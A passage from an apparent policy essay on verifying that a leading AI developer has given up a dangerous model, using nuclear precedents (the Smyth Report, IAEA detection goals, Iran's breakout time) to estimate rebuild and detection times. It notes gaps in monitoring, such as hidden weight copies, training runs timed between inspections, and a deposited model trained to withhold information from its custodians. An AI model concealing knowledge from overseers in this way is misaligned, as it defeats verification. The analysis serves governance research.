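Nobody can check that people have forgotten secret know-how, so a leader could publish its methods instead. The leader would then no longer have exclusive hold of them, and rivals could test the methods by using them.

Publishing the method ends the leader's monopoly, but the leader can still do everything it could do before, so it has relinquished no capability. A rival that can build the same system has less to fear from a false promise, which lowers L in the rule for standing down. The rival also has less to gain from a true promise, because the danger now comes from everyone who has read the method.

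On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published part of its knowledge in an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report. Smyth argued in his preface that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. He described how the project had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and outlined the simple gun-type bomb. In 1946 the American press reported that a high-school physics teacher had used the book to calculate the size of an atomic bomb.

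Smyth left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze the core from all sides. A physicist who checked every calculation in the book would have found it sound and learned nothing about implosion. In the inspectors' terms, the account was correct but incomplete. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in the foreword that military security limited what Smyth could tell, a warning that a leader trying to mislead its rivals would leave out.

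The Smyth Report gave the Soviet Union less than Klaus Fuchs did, but it helped Soviet scientists concentrate on fewer approaches than the Americans had tried in parallel. According to an article published by the IAEA, the "great disclosure" was the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb could be made. The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, but the United States still had its bombs and was building more.

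No government can take back what it has published, and it may not be able to stop others from publishing. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. It failed, and its objections confirmed some of the author's guesses. A student later found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

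A leader in AI could publish its methods, its weights or both. Anyone with enough chips could run published weights immediately, but rivals given only the methods would still need data and chips to train their own models. Either would help criminals as well as governments. The leader might also have little monopoly left to give up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so it excludes any better model that a company has kept private, and the gap may have changed during 2026.

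### What repeating the work can check

In August 1955, American, Soviet, British and French scientists presented measurements that their countries had made separately and in secret, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The measurements included how readily uranium and plutonium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The figures agreed closely, and each country could check the others' figures against its own instead of taking them on trust. However, the four governments had chosen what to release, and they did not include bomb designs.

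A rival that has not done the work has to start from the published recipe, as happened after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in January 2025. DeepSeek gave a model problems with known answers and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. It reported that a model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 47 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students.

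Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University tried to repeat this with the same freely available starting model. Their first attempt, using the published algorithm, scored only 30 per cent. They found and corrected several faults in the training, such as the model settling too early on a narrow range of answers. Their revised method reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps, and they published the code and data. The gap between 47 and 50 is too small to mean much, but the result showed that the basic method worked.

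A rival can learn more from the first attempt. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. It may have done so deliberately, or its staff may have found some choices too routine to write down. A failed repetition looks the same in both cases, so a leader that withheld a vital step could blame the failure on its rivals' lack of skill. A leader suspected of withholding something could respond by sending engineers to help, as South African operators helped the IAEA to understand their enrichment plant.

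Repetition therefore allows a rough balance, like the one for uranium:

unexplained performance = performance of the leader's known models − performance that outsiders reach with the published methods

In the DeepSeek case the gap was 17 percentage points at first, and it disappeared once the outsiders had corrected the training. If a large gap remained after a year of honest help, the rival would have good reason to think the leader was holding something back.

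The balance covers only models whose performance outsiders have measured. If the leader had found a better method but never released a model made with it, the known models would still match the published methods and the gap would be zero. Successfully repeating the published methods should therefore not lower the rival's suspicion that a better one exists. Anyone can see what the leader publishes and test it, but verifying that it has published everything is as hard as verifying that it has deleted every file.

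Repeating the largest training runs would also be expensive. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the 926 million chip-hours needed for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would cost about 1.9 billion dollars. Rivals could run a much smaller version instead, but then they would have to assume the method works equally well at full size.

### Telling an international body alone

A leader could avoid arming everyone by disclosing its methods only to an international body. American officials considered a version of this in March 1946, when consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote a report for a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. It proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants itself. The American plan of June 1946 grew out of their work.

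The consultants wanted the United States to release its knowledge in stages. At first, other governments would learn enough to discuss the plan sensibly, and the authority would receive more as needed. Once the whole system was working, no secrets about atomic energy would remain. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own research, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss signs of cheating.

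Disclosing in stages limits how much a leader risks at once and lets it stop if the others break the agreement, but it cannot recover what it has already disclosed. In the meantime, rivals have to accept that the leader still knows more than they do, which was one reason the Soviet Union distrusted the American plan.

An AI body could test disclosed methods on computers with no outside connection and tell governments only whether they worked. It could also keep a dated copy. If a model later appeared that none of the disclosed methods could explain, the body would have grounds to question the leader, although the leader might say it had made the discovery since. A government that did not trust the body's staff would have little reason to accept its verdict. The staff would also need enough skill to use the methods they were checking, and they would take that knowledge home, as British scientists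 did from Los Alamos. A single spy among them, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos, could pass the secret to another state.

### When models do the research

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected skill to fade because people retire and die. They also noted that the boundary between tacit and written knowledge moves as people build skills into machines. An AI model that can do research moves that boundary a long way, because some of the skill is then in the weights, which anyone can copy exactly and which do not deteriorate with age.

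This would make a hidden copy of the weights more valuable. A leader could dismiss its researchers, publish its methods and ship away most of its chips, but a hidden model that could do the researchers' work would preserve much of their ability. Inspectors would also have fewer people to interview, since a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need a handful. Rivals' own models could help them fill gaps in the published methods, which would make publication easier to check but also more dangerous.

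How much know-how a model preserves depends on its training data. A model trained only on public text would know public methods but have to rediscover its developer's secrets, while one trained on the developer's own code, notes and failed experiments could know a great deal more. Inspectors would therefore want the declaration to cover training data as well as weights.

A research model also needs chips to test its ideas. During a voluntary halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years, American weapons laboratories relied more on computer programs, and some staff came to trust them too much. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that the programs had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Similarly, a model kept on a few servers might continue to produce plausible ideas with no way to find out which ones worked at scale.

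Know-how stored in an AI model is in one respect easier to give up than know-how in people's memories, because inspectors could confine or wipe the model if monitors had covered every copy from the start. A custodian could also ask a deposited model, inside a sealed facility, how to train its successor. A detailed answer might reveal a method that the leader had not declared, but a poor answer would prove little, because the developer could have trained the model to withhold information.

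## How long it would take to rebuild

A leader could wipe its drives, ship away its chips and publish its methods, and still start again. Its former staff would remember how they had trained the model, and factories would go on making chips. Since nobody can prove that a capability has gone for ever, rivals need to know how long the leader would take to get it back. They could afford to stand down if

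rebuild time > time to detect rebuilding + time to respond

Suppose a leader would need twelve months to rebuild, and a rival would take two months to notice and six more to respond. The rival would have four months to spare. If the leader could rebuild in three months, it would finish five months before the rival could respond. A long rebuild time lowers L, the rival's loss if the leader breaks its word, so the rival can act on weaker evidence that the leader has given up the capability. It does not protect against a leader that secretly kept the capability, because that leader has nothing to rebuild.

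The IAEA's definition of a destroyed bomb part set no minimum rebuild time, but the diplomats who negotiated with Iran did set one.

### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators of the 2015 agreement were instructed to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Iran already had the scientists and industry to make a bomb, so the realistic aim, in the words of Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, was to make breakout "a more difficult and unattractive policy option".

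Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Producing 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, by a figure that Cochran quotes. The basic calculation is

breakout time = SWU needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU each does in a year)

Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does at most about 1 SWU a year, so 9,000 of them would need 5,000/9,000 of a year, or 6.7 months. Partly enriched uranium shortens the wait because some of the work is already done. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, published these estimates before the agreement:

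| Centrifuges | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 3.5 per cent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| About 18,000 IR-1s | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |

Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, almost enough for one bomb if enriched further, and a breakout time of two or three months.

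The 2015 agreement therefore limited both the machines and the stock. Iran could enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, down from some 19,000 centrifuges of various types, and keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. By the formula, 5,060 machines doing 1 SWU a year each would take just under twelve months to break out from natural uranium. The permitted stock would have shortened that, so the official figure of a year presumably assumed slower machines. Breakout time is inversely proportional to capacity, so Iran would have needed about 13 times as much capacity to break out within four weeks, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*

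Critics thought a year was too long an estimate because Iran could keep roughly 14,000 more centrifuges, mainly for spare parts. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them in storage. A Brookings post agreed but argued that installing and balancing them would take considerable time. The formula gives about three months if all 19,000 machines run from the first day. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* allowed for gradual reinstallation and put the figure for 2016 to 2019 at eight months.

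All these estimates concern declared plants. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would be more likely to use secret ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2015) doubted that the inspections then under discussion could establish that Iran had no large stock of undeclared centrifuges. A leader with a hidden plant could rebuild much faster than officially calculated, and rivals would take longer to detect the rebuilding.

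In other respects the estimates were cautious. They covered only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape it into a core and fit it into a working weapon. The Arms Control Association expected this to take several months or longer, though it would be easier to hide than enrichment. It also thought Iran very unlikely to break out to build a single untested bomb, and several bombs would have taken longer.

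The time needed stayed at a year only while the limits lasted. Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that 168 kilograms at that level would be enough for five warheads after another 480 SWU of enrichment. That is 96 SWU per warhead, about a fiftieth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The centrifuges then installed could have done it in two weeks or less. Even daily inspections would have given governments little time to respond.

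### Deterrence without weapons

Some strategists have argued that the ability to rebuild would make disarmament safe. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to 1946, when the consultants advising Acheson wanted the proposed international authority to spread its dangerous plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, so none would gain by moving first.

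Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that states abolish nuclear weapons but maintain an agreed level of readiness to rebuild them. Any state that rearmed would face others doing the same, so "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Michael Mazarr proposed a less radical version in a book he edited in 1997. Nuclear powers would store warheads, missiles and guidance sets separately, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

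Both proposals need a short rebuild time, because a threat to rearm in ten years would deter nobody. But a rival deciding whether to trust a leader's disarmament wants that leader's rebuild time to be long. The two aims are compatible only if others can respond faster than the leader can rebuild.

In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found deterrence theory, doubted that such a world would be stable. He compared asking who has the bomb to asking whether Switzerland has an army, to which he answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow. He thought a country's nuclear capability was best described by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce, and by when. In a major war or the approach to one, every government would have to assume that the others had begun to rearm, and the first to finish could bomb its enemies' factories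 or demand surrender. He therefore expected a dozen countries to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of foreign nuclear sites to attack.

The credibility condition provides a test of his argument. Suppose that two equally capable states have disarmed, and that each can respond to the other's rearming only by rearming itself. Each state's response time is then its own rebuild time. Each is safe only if the other takes longer to rebuild than it does, by enough to cover detection, and this cannot be true of both. Whichever state starts first will finish ahead by roughly the time the other took to notice.

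The dispute is about what a state could do with that lead. If rivals would notice within a month, Schell has to show that a month's monopoly would be useless, while Schelling has to show that it could decide a war. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who defended nuclear deterrence, added that an aggressor might not need the bomb at all. It could seize some territory before anyone had rebuilt, then count on the victim being reluctant to start a nuclear war to recover it.

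Several writers have responded to Schelling. Mazarr thought it "highly unlikely" that governments would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford, a former American arms-control official, saw no basis for this confidence, because the state ahead in rebuilding would have a strong incentive to strike before the other finished, unless the other's factories were invulnerable. Bruce Blair, who had long studied the control of nuclear forces, expected the first rebuilt weapons to steady the rest of the race. Ford replied that if weapons on alert have this effect, that is a reason not to dismantle them.

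*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) questions whether a handful of bombs would bring victory. It argues that destroying cities has not won wars, although Japan's surrender in August 1945 is the obvious counter-example, and historians still disagree about what caused it. It also expects that states willing to disarm would first have agreed on a swift conventional response to violations. This second point is more useful because it separates the time to respond from the time to rebuild. A state that can bomb a violator's factory or cut off its supplies within weeks does not need to rebuild its own weapons first.

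Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, accepted that the ability to rearm could be destabilising, but thought it could also be stabilising, because each state would know that others might follow if it rearmed. He wanted monitoring good enough that no state could begin rearming without others seeing it. In the two-state example, this would shrink the lead towards zero. He also expected governments to punish cheating more firmly once they could no longer tell themselves that their own arsenals would deter the cheat. Sir Michael Quinlan, a British nuclear strategist whom Sagan quotes, thought that relying on this would require "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan answered that a world of many nuclear powers requires it too, and that mistakes there would do more harm.

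Neither side can point to a case of former nuclear powers in a crisis, so the evidence comes from states that have never had the bomb but could build one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, partly because Japan had the technical ability to build a bomb. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) gives three conditions for gaining leverage from that ability. The state must be able to make bomb material, reassure others that it is not about to build a bomb, and have enough at stake for its threat to be believable. A leader that gave up its weapons but could rebuild in weeks would easily meet the first condition and keep some of the influence it claimed to have given up.

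A leader in AI would probably have less capable rivals, which would therefore need longer than the leader to build a comparable model. They could not rely on a race and would need agreed responses that worked faster, such as cutting off chip supplies or electricity. Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for when major powers may rearm after a violation. An AI agreement would need such rules just as much, because governments would use up the time they have if they began debating a response only after detecting a violation.

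### Rebuilding a model

A leader that had deleted its model would have to obtain chips, run the training again, and do the finishing work, meaning the later training and testing that make a raw model usable:

rebuild time = time to get chips + training compute / (chips × speed × utilisation) + finishing work

Training compute is the total number of operations the training takes, and utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it actually achieves. The middle term resembles the breakout formula, with operations in place of SWU and chips in place of centrifuges. Take a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the old American reporting threshold. On 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 30 per cent utilisation, training takes

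5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.67 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 193 days

With 10,000 chips it would take 5.3 years, and with a million, 19 days.

A version of the model saved partway through training is the equivalent of partly enriched uranium. A leader that deleted the finished weights but kept a version saved when training was 90 per cent complete would need only 19 days on 100,000 chips to rebuild the model.

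The comparison with nuclear weapons fails at the last stage of rebuilding. A state that has made one bomb must do most of the work again to make a second, so the number of weapons in Schelling's schedule rises gradually. An AI developer has nothing usable until late in training, but can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. So rivals could not count on a period in which the leader had only one copy.

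Better methods also reduce the training compute. If they improve threefold a year, training time falls to a third after one year, to 64 days on 100,000 chips and 1.8 years on 10,000. A leader with 10,000 chips could therefore finish sooner by waiting. It could do nothing for about nineteen months, then train with the improved methods in about eleven, finishing in two and a half years instead of 5.3. Inspectors would have no training run to find during the first nineteen months.

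### Four cases

The time a leader would need to rebuild, and so the time its rivals gain, depends on what it gives up. The ranges below are rough estimates for rebuilding the same model. They assume that finishing work takes one to three months, that a leader without chips would need at least three months to obtain and install new ones, and that assembling a new team would take six months to two years. Nobody has measured these times for a developer that gave up its capability.

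| Case | Rebuild time | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept | Hours to days | That a few servers are enough to do harm |
| Weights deleted, chips and methods kept | 7 weeks with a million chips, 9 months with 100,000 | That no partly trained version survived |
| Weights deleted, chips removed | 10 months with 100,000 new chips, nearly 3 years with 10,000 | That nobody sells or rents it more chips |
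| Weights deleted, chips removed, staff dispersed | 16 months to 5 years | That the team's skill is hard to replace |

If a copy of the weights survives, as in the first row, giving up chips and staff as well would hardly delay the leader's return.

Among the other rows, removing chips seems to delay rebuilding the longest, but this depends on controlling new supplies. If the 100,000 chips in the example are H100s, they provide less than 1 per cent of the computing power that chipmakers sold in 2025. A leader that could buy replacements would wait mainly for buildings and power connections, and one that could rent them from a cloud company would return to the situation in the second row within weeks. Uncounted chips would also shorten the delay. The ranges assume that the steps happen one after another, so a leader that prepared its data and code while waiting for chips would finish sooner.

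The estimate for dispersed staff is the least certain, because it depends on how much of their skill is tacit. The history of the bomb programmes does not settle how much is, and an AI developer could hire engineers from its competitors. If other companies can already build something close to the leader's model, the leader might need months instead of years to rebuild it with a new team.

### How soon others would notice

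The IAEA has formal goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect missing material. Cochran set them out in 2005 beside the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished bomb parts, assuming that it had prepared everything else:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
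| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the state would need to make bomb parts. A state that took HEU metal the day after an inspection could have the parts three weeks before the agency expected to notice. Cochran thought 7 to 10 days was a realistic time to make them, because Los Alamos had shaped the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that the goals left no time for diplomatic pressure and, for weapon-usable material, hardly enough for IAEA staff to write a report and its board to inform the Security Council. Limited money and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

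The goals can still deter a state that fears being caught afterwards, but they cannot meet the credibility condition for weapon-usable material. If a leader has such material, rivals need it removed, as it was from Kazakhstan, or diluted until it falls into the last row.

No comparable detection goal exists for hidden training runs, and nobody has measured how soon inspectors would notice one. Kimpson's sensor took seconds on a single chip, while Shavit's hashes would need to accumulate for about a month before inspectors could check a sample. If someone builds these systems, inspectors could therefore plausibly detect a hidden run at a declared data centre in one to two months.

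Suppose that detection takes a month, finishing work takes a month, and rivals want six months to respond. Training would then have to last at least six months, or 180 days, so the leader could keep at most about 107,000 chips:

5 × 10²⁶ / (180 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 107,000

With a million chips, the leader would finish training in 19 days, so the whole run could fall between monthly inspections. Using more chips makes a run easier to detect but leaves less time to respond. An agreement that let a leader keep its chips would therefore need continuous monitoring or physical limits on how many chips could work together.

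Undeclared data centres could take far longer to find. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz was not exposed until 2002, and Israel discovered a Syrian reactor in 2007, while it was still under construction. Both were large projects, whereas a site with 10,000 chips might go unnoticed for an entire run. Rivals should treat the detection time for such a site as unknown and rely instead on the run being slow with so few chips.

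### Why a proof expires

A rebuild time is true only for the date on which someone calculates it. With the training compute falling threefold a year and nothing else changing, the example develops as follows:

| Years after the agreement | Training compute needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 64 days | 1.8 years |
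| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 21 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7 days | 10 weeks |

If rivals need four months to detect and respond, and finishing work takes one month, a leader with 100,000 chips meets the condition with more than three months to spare on the day it signs. About eight months later that margin is gone, even though the leader has broken no rule and passed every inspection. The inspectors' original finding, that the leader had deleted its model and kept only 100,000 chips, is still correct, but it no longer means that rivals are safe.

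The rate of improvement is an assumption, but a lower rate would only delay the problem. If methods improved twofold a year, training on 100,000 chips would still take only 24 days after three years. The leader would not have to make the improvements itself, since it could use what other developers publish. Finishing work and the wait for chips would shrink less, so a leader without chips would take longer to rebuild than the table suggests.

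The Iran agreement had the same weakness. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, noted that breakout time would fall after ten years, when the limits on advanced centrifuges eased. One of Iran's newer models, the IR-2m, does about 5 SWU a year, so a fifth as many machines can do the same work. Experience also makes rebuilding faster. When the Institute for Science and International Security modelled a revived agreement, it assumed that Iran could reinstall one cascade (a linked group of centrifuges) a week, based on what it had managed since 2018. *Coming Up Short*, a post on the blog Strategic Simplicity, calculates that even removing all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium would give a breakout time of only six or seven months. That figure assumes that Iran would have replacement centrifuges available, which is the hardest part to know, but it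 is plausible because the newer machines work so much faster.

Keeping the margin would mean tightening the limits as training methods improve. To keep training time at 193 days, the leader in the example would have to cut its chips from 100,000 to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Few companies or governments would agree in advance to such large cuts. The alternative is to shorten the time needed to detect a run and respond to it, with monitoring that detects a run within days and responses that governments have already agreed. Either way, someone has to recalculate the rebuild time regularly, and the leader has to keep admitting inspectors. The IAEA's team in South Africa recognised in 1993 that dismantling would not settle the matter, and its objectives included future strategies for "maintaining assurance that the nuclear weapons capability would not be regenerated".

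Inspection may not be needed forever, because a rebuilt model would give the leader no decisive advantage once rivals had better models and defences. But a capability that harms people directly stays dangerous even when others have it too, and rivals that slowed their own work under the agreement would take longer to catch up. Inspectors would need to monitor the leader's chips and training runs until those rivals' defences could withstand the model the leader had given up.
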